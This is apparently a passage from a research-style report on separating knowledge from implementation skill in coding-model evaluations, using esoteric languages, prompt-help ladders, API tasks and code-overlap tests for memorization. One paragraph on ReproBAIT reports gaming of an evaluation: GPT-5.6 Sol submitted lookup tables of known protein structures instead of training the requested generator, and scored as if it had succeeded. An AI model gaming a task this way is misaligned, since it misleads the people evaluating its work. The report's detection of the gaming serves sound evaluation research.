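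The scores also don't rise with the amount of published code. Brainfuck has more than 20 times as many tagged projects as Befunge-98, but the models scored lower in Brainfuck. The tags are a rough measure, since many Brainfuck projects are probably interpreters written in other languages. Still, if a shortage of published code were the main cause of the low scores, Brainfuck should have been the easiest of the five languages.

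Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they can't prove scarcity is the cause. Proving it would require training models on different amounts of an invented language of matched complexity.

### The same problems with an interpreter

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six coding agents. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in a language in one session and kept its files between problems. It could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times, but had only three submissions per problem. After each submission, it saw how many hidden tests it had passed, but not the tests themselves.

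| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The numbers are problems solved out of 80. They are quite stable, since three separate sessions never differed by more than two problems.

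GPT-5.4 scored 2.5% on Brainfuck with a single answer and 98.8% as an agent. On Whitespace, its score rose from 0% to 100%. The model had the same training data in both studies, so scarce data alone doesn't explain the low single-answer scores. Brainfuck was also the hardest language, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents, even though it has the most published code of the four.

The six models also differed far more in the four rare languages than on SWE-bench Verified. Their averages over the rare languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%, while their SWE-bench Verified scores range from 73.0% to 79.6%. A model's score on familiar code is therefore a poor guide to how it will do in an unfamiliar language. The difference doesn't show that recall evens out the scores on SWE-bench Verified, because the two kinds of task have little in common.

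### Programs that write Brainfuck

The best agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, rather than writing Brainfuck themselves. The instructions didn't suggest this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the first three Brainfuck problems by hand. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and the model's handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote Python functions that generate Brainfuck and used them to produce a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests. The functions keep track of the pointer, so if it is on cell 2 and the next step needs cell 6, they write `>>>>`. They also store numbers one decimal digit per cell, so 999 + 1 doesn't overflow, and keep the sign in a separate cell. Opus reused the functions for multiplication and later problems. For Whitespace, it wrote a similar generator before attempting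 the first problem, so it never had to type invisible characters.

The generators didn't have to be in Python. When Sharma and colleagues required JavaScript or Rust instead, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, compared with 64 with Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with either Rust or Python.

When generators were forbidden, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 to 29 out of 80, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. Including those from the earlier study, GPT-5.4 now has four results on the same problems.

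| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Give a single answer | 2 of 80 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing the test results | 5 of 80 |
| Work as an agent, but write the Brainfuck directly | 29 of 80 |
| Work as an agent and use generators | 79 of 80 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that metaprogramming is an important cause of the high scores. That is very likely true, but their experiment on 50 problems may overstate its effect. The main text describes the ban on metaprogramming as the only change, but according to the appendix, enforcing it meant removing the agents' access to the command line. Agents normally ran their test programs there, so the ban may also have limited testing. A cleaner experiment would keep the Brainfuck interpreter as a separate tool and block all other programs.

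The first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the last two either. The agents had a different description of each language and could reuse earlier work. The two descriptions of Shakespeare conflict, because a sample solution from the first study contains the line "You are 72", which the second study's instructions list as invalid.

Generators also change what the test measures. An agent that uses one is mostly programming in Python, a language it knows well. It may also be partly retrieving the generator's design, since people have published programs that translate other languages into Brainfuck. An evaluator who allows generators should include published ones when counting available implementations. And because the agent builds the generator once and then reuses it, solving 79 problems doesn't show that it built what it needed from scratch 79 times. Starting each problem with an empty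 folder would show how often it can do that.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the strongest of the six agents, but stronger models have come out since. GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, so the public set can show little improvement in newer agents unless the evaluator restricts their tools. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months from November 2026, and sometimes to add another language.

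### Knowing the strategy and carrying it out

The weaker agents may have failed because they didn't think of using a generator, or because they couldn't build a good one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them help based on the stronger agents' work. In one condition, the agents received written advice to generate Brainfuck from Python, give each value a fixed cell, store numbers as decimal digits, test zero and negative numbers, and correct the generator instead of its output. In the other, they also received helper code, such as Python functions for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers in Brainfuck. Neither condition included solutions to any of the problems.

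| Agent's model | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet solved only 12 Brainfuck problems when it had the whole strategy in writing, but 64 with the helper code, as many as Opus. Sharma and colleagues infer that the main difficulty for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini was writing the code to carry out the strategy, rather than coming up with the idea. Their records of the runs support this, since the weaker agents usually accepted the advice and started on a generator, but the generator produced faulty Brainfuck or the agents skipped the difficult test cases.

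A model that passes the check described earlier, in which it explains an idea before coding it, may know what to do and still fail because the implementation is too difficult for it. Sonnet could presumably have passed such a check on this strategy after reading the advice, and its score would have stayed the same.

However, the helper code also provided knowledge. To print the number 255, a Brainfuck program has to divide repeatedly by 10, keep the remainders and print them in reverse order as characters. The instructions described this in one line, but Brainfuck has no division command, and the helper code showed how to divide without one. So Sonnet may have known the overall strategy but not smaller methods like this one. The researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by adding a third kind of help, a step-by-step description of every helper function without any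 code.

The Befunge-98 results are harder to explain. The helper code was only a simulator that runs Befunge-98 programs, and the agents already had an interpreter, yet GPT-5.4 mini went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. Perhaps it used the simulator's code as an exact definition of the language, or changed it to trace where its programs went wrong. Ready-made parts for a generator can't have caused the gain, because the helper code contained none.

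Nothing helped Haiku much, apparently because it wasn't skilled enough to combine the parts into a working program. When Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs allowed per problem, from three to unlimited, Opus improved with more runs in both languages, while Haiku stayed near the bottom. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck.

### PyLang, an invented language

In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a language, PyLang, so that models could not have seen any code in it. PyLang looks like JavaScript, with braces and semicolons, which makes it much easier to read than Brainfuck. But it has no `for` loops and almost no built-in functions. Turning text into a number, which Python does with `int("42")`, takes 10 to 15 lines in PyLang because the program has to do it digit by digit.

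The researchers used 251 Codeforces problems and 101 from MBPP. Each prompt included the full code of the PyLang interpreter, so the model had an exact definition of the language. The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with various additions to the prompt.

| Language and prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PyLang, interpreter code only | 16.5% |
| PyLang, with rules about unsupported syntax | 37.4% |
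| PyLang, with sample code for common steps | 40.3% |
| PyLang, with both | 58.0% |
| Python | 87.5% |

The sample code showed how to split up the input and convert it to numbers. The main rule was that a program can't look up a value in a table with `arr[i][j]` and has to fetch the row first. Without this help, models kept using `for` loops and functions that PyLang doesn't have. PyLang's resemblance to familiar languages may have contributed to these errors, much as the usual meanings of + and − misled models when Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped them.

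A judge model then compared the algorithms in Sonnet's programs. Sonnet's Python and PyLang solutions used the same algorithm for 78.6% of the problems, about the same as for Python and Java (80.2%). Sonnet solved 112 problems in Python but not in PyLang, and only eight in PyLang but not in Python. For 75% of the 112, it used the same algorithm in both languages. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model usually finds the right approach but can't turn it into working PyLang.

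That seems right, but the trouble could be either that PyLang is unfamiliar or that its programs are longer, typically three to five times as long as in Python. The researchers therefore looked at the 238 problems whose Python solutions rely little on built-in functions. The gap there was still 28.2 points, which they regard as a purer measure of the model's difficulty with the language. But at most 101 of those problems can be from MBPP, so at least 137 are from Codeforces. The researchers say that virtually every PyLang solution to a Codeforces problem begins with about 35 lines that convert the input. The sample code covered this step, but the model still had to fit it into a longer program.

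A training experiment gives better evidence about available implementations, because it changes how much PyLang a model has seen without changing how hard the language is. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B on solutions to 2,250 problems, written in PyLang for some copies and in Python for others. The PyLang score rose from 7.4% to 47.2%, while the Python score rose from 54.0% to 63.6%, so the PyLang gain was about 30 percentage points larger.

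Much of this gain came from learning to write valid code. The share of the model's PyLang programs with syntax errors fell from 77.2% before training to 2.5% after. The model can't simply have memorized the answers, because it also improved from 24.8% to 44.5% on the MBPP problems, which were not in the training set. So published code seems to help even when it solves other problems, and an evaluator who searches only for solutions to the task itself will miss this help. The remaining 16.4-point gap between PyLang and Python could be due to longer programs or to the model having seen much more Python.

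### Ordinary languages

Models' scores also differ between languages that all have plenty of published code. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 open models in 12 popular languages. It took problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming contest problems, and converted the tests so that every program reads its input as text and prints its answer. This lets the same tests work in every language. The table gives scores for four of the models on problems from February to May 2025, each averaged over ten runs.

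| Model | Python | C++ | JavaScript | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium reasoning) | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 58.9% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.5% | 26.9% | 6.3% | 28.8% | 24.7% |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 in Python but solved almost nothing in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B did as well in Rust as in Python, so Rust itself doesn't make these problems too hard, and Rust code is common. Ivanova and colleagues attribute gaps like this to training that concentrated on Python. A low score in an ordinary language may therefore reflect how a developer trained a particular model, even when plenty of code was available.

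Comparing models helps here in a way it doesn't for EsoLang-Bench's single answers, because if at least one model does equally well in both languages, the new language can't be much harder for these tasks. When every model fails, as with Whitespace, the evaluator can't rule out that the language itself is much harder.

A low score in a language may also have causes other than missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 28.8% of problems in TypeScript but 6.3% in JavaScript, although TypeScript is essentially JavaScript with added information about types. A model that can write one should be able to write the other. The likely cause is a simpler error, such as reading the input incorrectly, and Ivanova and colleagues warn that their strict input and output format can cause such failures. Evaluators should read a sample of the failed programs before blaming missing knowledge, both here and in AlgoREval's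 results across languages.

### Separating the language from the extra work

Rare, invented and ordinary languages answer somewhat different questions.

| Language | Published code | Extra difficulty compared with Python | What a lower score can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, such as Brainfuck | Little | Very large | Trouble with scarce code, awkward commands or both |
| Invented, such as PyLang | None before its release | Moderate, mainly from longer programs | Trouble using a language learned from the prompt |
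| Ordinary, such as Rust | Plenty | Usually small | Uneven training across languages |

An invented language is the best starting point for measuring the effect of a lack of published code, but the evaluator still needs to control for the extra work of programming without the usual features. One way is to ask for the same solutions in Python, allowing only the features that PyLang has, and use a parser to reject programs that contain `for`, `int` or any other forbidden feature. If Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% under these restrictions, 12.5 of the 29.5 points between its Python and PyLang scores would come from losing the usual features and 17 from the unfamiliar language. The 12.5 points could include some loss of recall, because people rarely publish Python written this way.

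The same control works for Brainfuck. The evaluator could define eight Python commands, one for each symbol, and allow the model to use nothing else. The programs would be just as long and tedious, but written in a familiar notation. If the model did no better with these commands than with the symbols, the unfamiliar notation wouldn't be the main obstacle.

The evaluator could also invent a language as easy as Python by replacing every keyword and function name with a made-up word and giving the model the list. Programs would keep the same length and structure, and no published code would use those words. But a model could write a remembered Python solution and swap the words, which would still be retrieval. A language further from Python makes translation harder, but it usually makes the programming harder too. The drop in the renamed language therefore probably understates how much a model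 depends on published code, while the drop in Brainfuck overstates it.

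## Supplying the missing knowledge and measuring what remains

Switching to a new programming language changes both what a model can recall and how hard the program is to write. An evaluator can separate the two by keeping the task the same and changing only how much help the prompt gives. If a model fails without help but succeeds once the prompt explains the idea, it probably lacked that knowledge. If it still fails, it more likely had trouble implementing the idea. Neither inference is certain, because an explanation can omit something the model needs or trigger recall of stored code.

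### Six levels of help

The Rust task from earlier, which asks for the cheapest set of links whose removal splits a network in two, could have these versions:

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it suggests if the model first succeeds here |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | The problem, the input format and the required function | The model needs no help |
| Name of the method | "Use the Stoer–Wagner algorithm" | It knew the method but didn't choose it |
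| Explanation | How each round adds points, records a weight and merges two points | It didn't know the steps or couldn't recall them |
| Pseudocode | The same steps as loops and assignments | It couldn't turn the explanation into an exact procedure |
| Interface documentation | How to call the permitted network library | It lacked facts about the software |
| Working fragment | Rust code for one round | It couldn't write that part itself |

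An evaluator can add interface documentation at any level. It doesn't really belong between pseudocode and code, since a model can learn an algorithm perfectly without learning the names of a library's functions.

Each condition should run in a fresh session. If the model gets the explanation after a failed attempt in the same session, the gain will include the benefit of retrying. The reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the hidden tests should be the same in every condition.

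### Contest problems with the official explanation

Programming contests suit this method because the organisers often publish an explanation of each solution. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) uses 83 problems from seven university-level contests held between 2017 and 2025, along with the official explanations and tests. Each of 19 models wrote a C++ program for every problem under three conditions, with one attempt in each. The model worked from the problem alone, from the problem and an explanation it had first written itself, or from the problem and the official explanation.

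| Model | Problem only | Own explanation first | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

The middle column serves as a control because writing an explanation lets a model reason for longer without giving it new information. On average, this made no difference, so the gain from the official explanations seems to come from their content. An older study, *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024), also found no significant benefit from asking a model to describe its solution and write pseudocode before the program.

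DeepSeek-R1 is the exception. It solved 24 problems alone and 38 after writing its own explanations, so on some problems it could produce the idea but didn't when it went straight to code. An evaluator who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed its whole gain to missing knowledge.

Supplying the official explanation removed only about a fifth of the average model's failures. GPT-5's failures fell from 27 to 14, and 11 of those 14 were in the hardest third of the problems. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Today's best would probably solve far more of the problems unaided, but the comparison works the same way for any model that still fails some.

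### What the remaining failures consist of

Hadhoud and colleagues blame implementation for the errors that models still make when given an official explanation, but their own results cast some doubt on this. When three models wrote programs from explanations by other, mostly stronger models, in some cases those explanations worked better than the official ones. If a clearer explanation can turn a failure into a success, implementation wasn't the only obstacle.

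The official explanations were written for experienced contestants. One leaves the proof of its central rule as an exercise, and another does the same with a linear-time solution. An expert compared the official and model-written explanations for one contest and found a DeepSeek-R1 explanation easier to follow than the official one, although both described the same algorithm.

To separate the two causes more directly, the researchers had the same expert, a medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics, judge 22 explanations by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They then compared these judgments with the results of the programs based on the explanations. Of the 15 correct explanations, 12 led to programs that passed. None of the seven incorrect ones did. So seven of the ten failures began with a faulty plan and three with a sound one.

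In one faulty plan, DeepSeek-R1 let students move to any empty seat, although the problem allowed only moves to the seat next to them. In one of the three sound plans, its program was too slow because it converted numbers to text at every check. This is a small sample from one contest, but reading the plans shows where each failure began, which pass rates alone don't show. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert on whether the plan was correct in 18 of the 22 cases, so a judge model could probably do a first review of a larger set.

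Across all the problems, the most common failure was a wrong answer. Giving models the official explanations reduced wrong answers, but programs that didn't compile remained common for some models, especially o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The compile failures across all three conditions include 91 runs, out of 4,731, where the model declined the problem, stopped after an explanation or answered in a language other than C++. An evaluator should count such cases separately, like the refusals in tests for memorized solutions.

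Hadhoud and colleagues also let four open models revise their work up to five times. Revising the program after learning only the type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout, helped more than revising the explanation. So some failures that look like a lack of implementation skill after one attempt are mistakes the model can correct.

### Programming interfaces a model does not know

A contest explanation supplies an idea, but in everyday programming the missing knowledge is often a fact, such as the name of a function in a new version of a library. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks built around such gaps. An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a library that other programs can call. In these tasks, each API is a single function or other callable item.

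They first installed two versions of each Python library, one from December 2023 or earlier and one from later, and listed the APIs that were new or had changed. They then generated short programs with a gap that the model had to fill by calling one of these APIs. They kept a task in a model's set only if that model failed it three times without help and a strong model could solve it with all the information. The main set, for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, has 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs.

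The information about each API comes in four parts, which the researchers supplied separately and together. The grader checks that the program runs and calls the right API correctly.

| Information in the prompt | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Description of how the API behaves | 3.2% |
| Its name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
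| All four parts | 71.4% |

Descriptions probably did so badly because they needn't include the function's name. Without any information, the model chose the wrong API or none in 83.1% of tasks, and supplying just the name cut this to 41.9%. Adding the parameters then reduced argument errors from 19.4% of tasks to 6.6%. An example shows both the name and the arguments in use, which may be why examples worked best for all six models tested.

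Parameter lists helped much more when an API had changed than when it was new. Adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed APIs, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. A model may remember the old version of a changed API, and an example that doesn't use the changed parameter won't correct that memory.

The 71.4% shows that missing information caused most of the failures on these tasks, since the model could write the rest of the program once it had the facts. It doesn't measure how often missing API knowledge causes failures in ordinary work, because the researchers selected the tasks in a way that kept the unaided pass rate close to zero.

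The researchers looked at 348 tasks on which the model had all four parts, and it failed 100 of them. It still didn't choose the right API in 33, the surrounding code was wrong in 37, and the other 30 had faulty imports, syntax, arguments or data types. In 24 of the 348 tasks, the model wrote the function's behaviour itself instead of calling the function. The grader rejects such programs even if they do the job, so not all of these failures show that the model couldn't write working code.

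Liu, Peng and colleagues reduced the remaining failures by training copies of the model on tasks about other APIs, using two methods. With information about the tested APIs in the prompt, the pass rate on the 348 tasks rose from 71.3% to 82.8% with one method and 85.3% with the other. Without that information, neither copy passed more than 2.3%. The training had therefore improved the model's ability to use supplied information without teaching it the tested APIs. The simple division into knowledge and implementation leaves out this ability. A model that fails even with a good explanation may be able to write the code but be poor at working from documentation.

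### Research papers as the supplied idea

An evaluator can use a recent paper to test a model on an idea it can't have learned. For *ResearchCodeBench*, Hua, Hua and colleagues (2025) took 212 tasks from 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 and 2025. They removed the code that implements each paper's new contribution and asked models to fill it in, given the paper and the surrounding code. Tests based on the original implementation check the result.

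Hua and colleagues also ran the tasks without the paper. Larger and more capable models gained more from having it, and the researchers take this as a sign that these models rely on the scientific description rather than on memorized code. That is plausible, but weaker models may gain less because they can't implement the method with or without the paper, rather than because they have memorized the answer.

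Performance dropped sharply on the thirteen papers that appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the study. Hua and colleagues conclude that models can't rely on memorized code for new papers. The drop fits that conclusion, but it could also reflect harder tasks in the newer papers. On a separate hard subset, the best model passed only 33%.

Combining the two comparisons would help decide between these explanations. Suppose a model without the papers passes 50% of the older tasks and 20% of the newer ones. If supplying the papers raises these rates to 55% and 50%, the newer tasks were difficult mainly because the model didn't know the ideas. If the rates rise to 55% and 25%, not knowing the ideas explains little of the gap. The newer code may instead be harder to write, or the model may have memorized the older code.

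Using recent papers protects such a benchmark only for a while. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), which supplies the algorithm's description from the paper along with the project's code, used papers from 2024 to reduce leakage. A model trained since then may have learned the published code for all 100 of the benchmark's tasks. An evaluator therefore has to divide the papers separately for each model, according to whether they appeared before or after its training cutoff.

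### Abstract or full paper

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of information on a larger scale. Four coding agents were asked to rebuild three published AI tools used in biology. They were given the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Each agent had three attempts per tool and condition. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance on one measure as a percentage of the original's, so it can exceed 100%.

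For ProteinMPNN, a widely used tool from 2022, the average score rose from 84.5% with the abstract to 92.2% with the paper, and all four agents improved. For the second tool, which is closed-source, every agent averaged about 100% with the abstract alone, so the paper could not raise scores further. For the third, RFdiffusion3, scores varied so much between attempts that the paper's effect was unclear.

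The small gain on ProteinMPNN could mean that the abstract contains most of what an agent needs, or that agents remembered the rest. To check for recall, the researchers had a judge model search the records of each run for details of the original implementation that weren't in the supplied material, and used a program to look for stretches of at least 25 code tokens that matched the original code exactly.

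The judge found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN runs. In the code comparison, an average of 6.3% of Claude Opus 5's code matched the original when the model had only the abstract, compared with 1.6% when it had the paper. This difference is consistent with the agent filling gaps in its information from memory, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure.

Some of the judge's flags were probably false positives. The judge flagged three runs for the closed-source tool, all from the same agent when given the full paper. The agent may have taken the details from the paper or worked them out.

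On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% in both conditions without building the tool. The task was to train a program that generates new protein structures, but in all six attempts the agent submitted a lookup table of known structures. The researchers found this by comparing its outputs with a public database, where 86–98% of the outputs in each attempt had a nearly identical match. From the scores alone, it would have seemed that the agent could reproduce the tool from an abstract and gained nothing from the paper.

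ReproBAIT also ran the original training code under the same time and hardware limits, a control that other studies could use. The code reached 89% of the published performance for ProteinMPNN but produced no usable structures for RFdiffusion3. An agent's failure on RFdiffusion3 is weak evidence about its knowledge or programming ability, since even the complete original code failed without adjustment.

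### Help that contains the code

Pseudocode can be so detailed that the model only has to translate it. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) offers 300 tasks with the problem alone, the pseudocode alone or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the pseudocode, and the reference implementation follows it closely. Passing with such pseudocode shows that a model can write Python, but not necessarily that it could implement the idea from an explanation.

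The pseudocode-only setting is a good way to detect help that gives away the solution. If a model passes without seeing the coding problem, the pseudocode contains nearly the whole solution. The evaluator can test an explanation or a code fragment the same way.

Official contest explanations need this check too. Hadhoud and colleagues reprint one that includes pseudocode for the main update step, so it covers two levels of the ladder. Usage examples can also resemble the answer too closely. When Liu, Peng and colleagues replaced their examples with new ones that had not been used to create or select the tasks, pass rates fell, but the ranking of the different kinds of information stayed the same.

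A model given working code can learn techniques from it as well as reuse it. The helper code in the Brainfuck experiments, for instance, showed how to do operations that the written advice only named.

### Help that distracts or reminds

Extra information can make a model worse. Llama-3.3-70B solved one of the 28 medium-difficulty contest problems on its own and none with the official explanations. A difference of one problem could be chance, but the prompts also told models to follow the explanation exactly, which could lead a model to abandon an approach that worked. Maveli and colleagues suggest that such interference is one reason hints and code samples barely changed the average on AlgoREval.

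In NovelAPIBench, a larger test, the pass rate with all four kinds of information fell from 71.4% when the researchers supplied the information directly to 51.0% when a search program chose five passages from a pool about many APIs. The search often missed the right API, but even on 960 tasks where it found the right one in every condition compared, the pass rate was 6.4 points lower than with directly supplied information. Irrelevant passages may have distracted the model, or the search may have returned only part of what the model needed.

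A net gain can hide this kind of harm, so the evaluator should count the tasks that change in each direction. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks alone and 70 with an explanation, because it gains 18 tasks and loses eight. Some of these changes will be due to chance. If a second run without the explanation gains five tasks and loses five, the explanation probably helped on about 13 tasks and hurt on about three. A control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length would show whether length alone causes some of the losses.

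Help can also prompt recall. A model that has encountered the Stoer–Wagner algorithm may retrieve a complete program from the name alone, which would be no use to a model that hasn't. If the name works as well as the explanation, the model already had the knowledge and needed only a reminder. ReproBAIT's abstract-only prompt includes the paper's title and the tool's name, so even the condition with the least information could prompt recall. Testing a version without the names would show how much they contribute.

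An explanation without a name can also trigger recall. Of the 83 contest problems, 49 came from public repositories, and a model may have learned code for them that it retrieves only after reading the official explanation. The other 34 came from university exams whose explanations had never been public, so comparing the gains on the two groups would help check this. An evaluator writing new tasks can test further by altering a problem so that the remembered program fails, then explaining the method for the altered version. If the model passes, it has at least adapted what it remembered.

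### The order in which help is added

The gain from one kind of help depends on what the prompt already contains. In NovelAPIBench, the pass rate was 43.0% with only the name and parameters, 67.2% with only examples, and 69.5% with both. Without any help, it was close enough to zero to ignore here.

| Order | Gain from name and parameters | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name and parameters first | 43.0 points | 26.5 points |
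| Examples first | 2.3 points | 67.2 points |

The name and parameters add 43 points when the evaluator supplies them first, but only two when they follow the examples, because the examples already contain most of what the parameter list provides. Averaging over the two orders gives about 23 points for the name and parameters and 47 for the examples. This average, called the Shapley value, treats both kinds of help equally, but it doesn't predict how much either would add to a particular prompt.

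The five kinds of help in the ladder can be combined in 32 ways and added in 120 orders, too many for most evaluations to test. A practical choice is to add help from the least revealing to the most, then rerun the full set with one kind removed at a time. If removing the explanation changes nothing, the idea it contains may still be essential, since the pseudocode could also supply it. The evaluator should publish the pass rate for every condition so that readers can see which help was already present when each gain occurred.

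## Comparing the submitted code with existing code

An evaluator can compare a model's submitted programs with published code that the model may have learned. Probes for stored answers show what a model can recall when asked, whereas this comparison examines the same programs that earned the score. The evaluator needs only a copy of the published code, without extra runs or access to the model's internals.

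### Counting shared token sequences

The usual method is to split both programs into tokens and count the short sequences they share. Suppose the reference implementation contains `total = total + price * count` and the submitted program contains `total = total + price * n`. Each line has seven tokens, which make five overlapping sequences of three.

| Sequence in the submitted line | Also in the reference? |
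|---|---|
| `total = total` | Yes |
| `= total +` | Yes |
| `total + price` | Yes |
| `+ price *` | Yes |
| `price * n` | No |

Four of the five match, so the overlap is 80%. Now suppose the model keeps `count` but renames `total`, and writes `sum = sum + price * count`. This line does the same calculation, but only its last two sequences match, so the overlap falls to 40%.

*E2E-SWE* uses sequences of 12 tokens. If G is the collection of all such sequences in the generated code and R is the collection from the reference implementation, then

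overlap = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where the bars mean the number of sequences. Repeats count separately, so a sequence that appears three times in the generated code and twice in the reference adds two matches.

Longer sequences make chance matches rarer, but small edits then hide more of the similarity. With 12-token sequences, each changed token breaks up to 12 of them. If a model changed every twelfth token, its overlap would be zero even though 92% of its tokens were the same. The evaluator could undo any renaming by replacing all variable names with one placeholder before comparing, but then every line that adds a product to a running total would match the example above.

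The formula divides by the size of the generated code, so it measures how much of the submission matches, not how much of the original the model reproduced. A model that submits only one module, copied from a project ten times that size, scores 100%, while one that copies the whole project and adds the same amount of its own code scores about 50%. A second score, dividing the number of matches by |R|, would distinguish these cases.

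### Memorized projects in E2E-SWE

The agents in E2E-SWE start with only a specification and an empty folder, and have no internet access. The 186 tasks come from public GitHub projects in 11 programming languages, with a median size of 7,360 lines. The researchers wrote new specifications and tests, but a model may have learned the original code.

They ran each of 13 models four times on every task to get the pass rates, and measured overlap on one run per model.

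| Model | Pass rate | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 11.7–51.8% | 11–32% | 0 | 0 |

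An overlap of 98% across a whole project is very hard to explain without memorization. The agents had no copy of the original and no way to download one, and eight of the 13 models never exceeded 33% overlap on the same specifications. But a model can do well without reproducing this much text. GPT-5.6 Sol came third, and its overlap never exceeded 14%.

On tasks where the overlap exceeded 50%, Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on its other tasks, while Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's 5.3 points higher. A complete, exact copy of the original should pass, so the failures on these tasks probably came from gaps or small mistakes in what the model remembered, or in the code it wrote to fill the gaps. Most models wrote far fewer lines than the original project contains, so even code that closely matches the original can leave out required features.

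### How much recall could have raised Claude Opus 5's score

Suppose Opus 5's whole 9.6-point advantage on the 25 high-overlap tasks came from recall. Those tasks are 13.4% of the benchmark, so recall would have added

9.6 × 25/186 ≈ 1.3 points

to the overall score. Without it, Opus 5 would have scored about 66.4% instead of 67.7%, still the highest result. The same calculation gives 0.7 points for Opus 4.8 and slightly less than zero for Fable 5.

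The estimate is very uncertain because 25 tasks are so few. A 9.6-point difference and an overall rate of 67.7% imply that Opus 5 passed about 76% of the high-overlap tasks and 66.4% of the rest. If each task counts as one pass or fail, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/25 + 0.664 × 0.336/161) ≈ 0.18

or 18 points either way. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −9 to +28 points, and the effect on the overall score from about −1.2 to +3.7 points. Averaging over four runs reduces the margin somewhat, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only 25 different projects.

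A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes Opus 5 would have passed the 25 tasks without recall as often as it passed the rest, but the memorized projects may be harder. If Opus 5 would have passed only 40% of those tasks without recall, then recall raised its pass rate by 36 points on them and 4.8 points overall. If it would have failed them all, recall added 10.2 points overall. The memorized projects may instead be easier, in which case the estimate of 1.3 points is too high.

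If, for example, the pass rate of the models with little overlap were 10 points lower on the same 25 tasks than on the other 161, that would suggest the 25 are harder, and that recall gave Opus 5 an advantage of nearly 20 points on them, or about 2.6 points overall. This estimate assumes that roughly the same projects are difficult for all the models.

These figures exclude recall on tasks below the 50% threshold. A model might remember only the hardest tenth of a project and write the rest itself. Its overlap would be low, but the remembered part could determine whether it passed.

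### Matches without memorization

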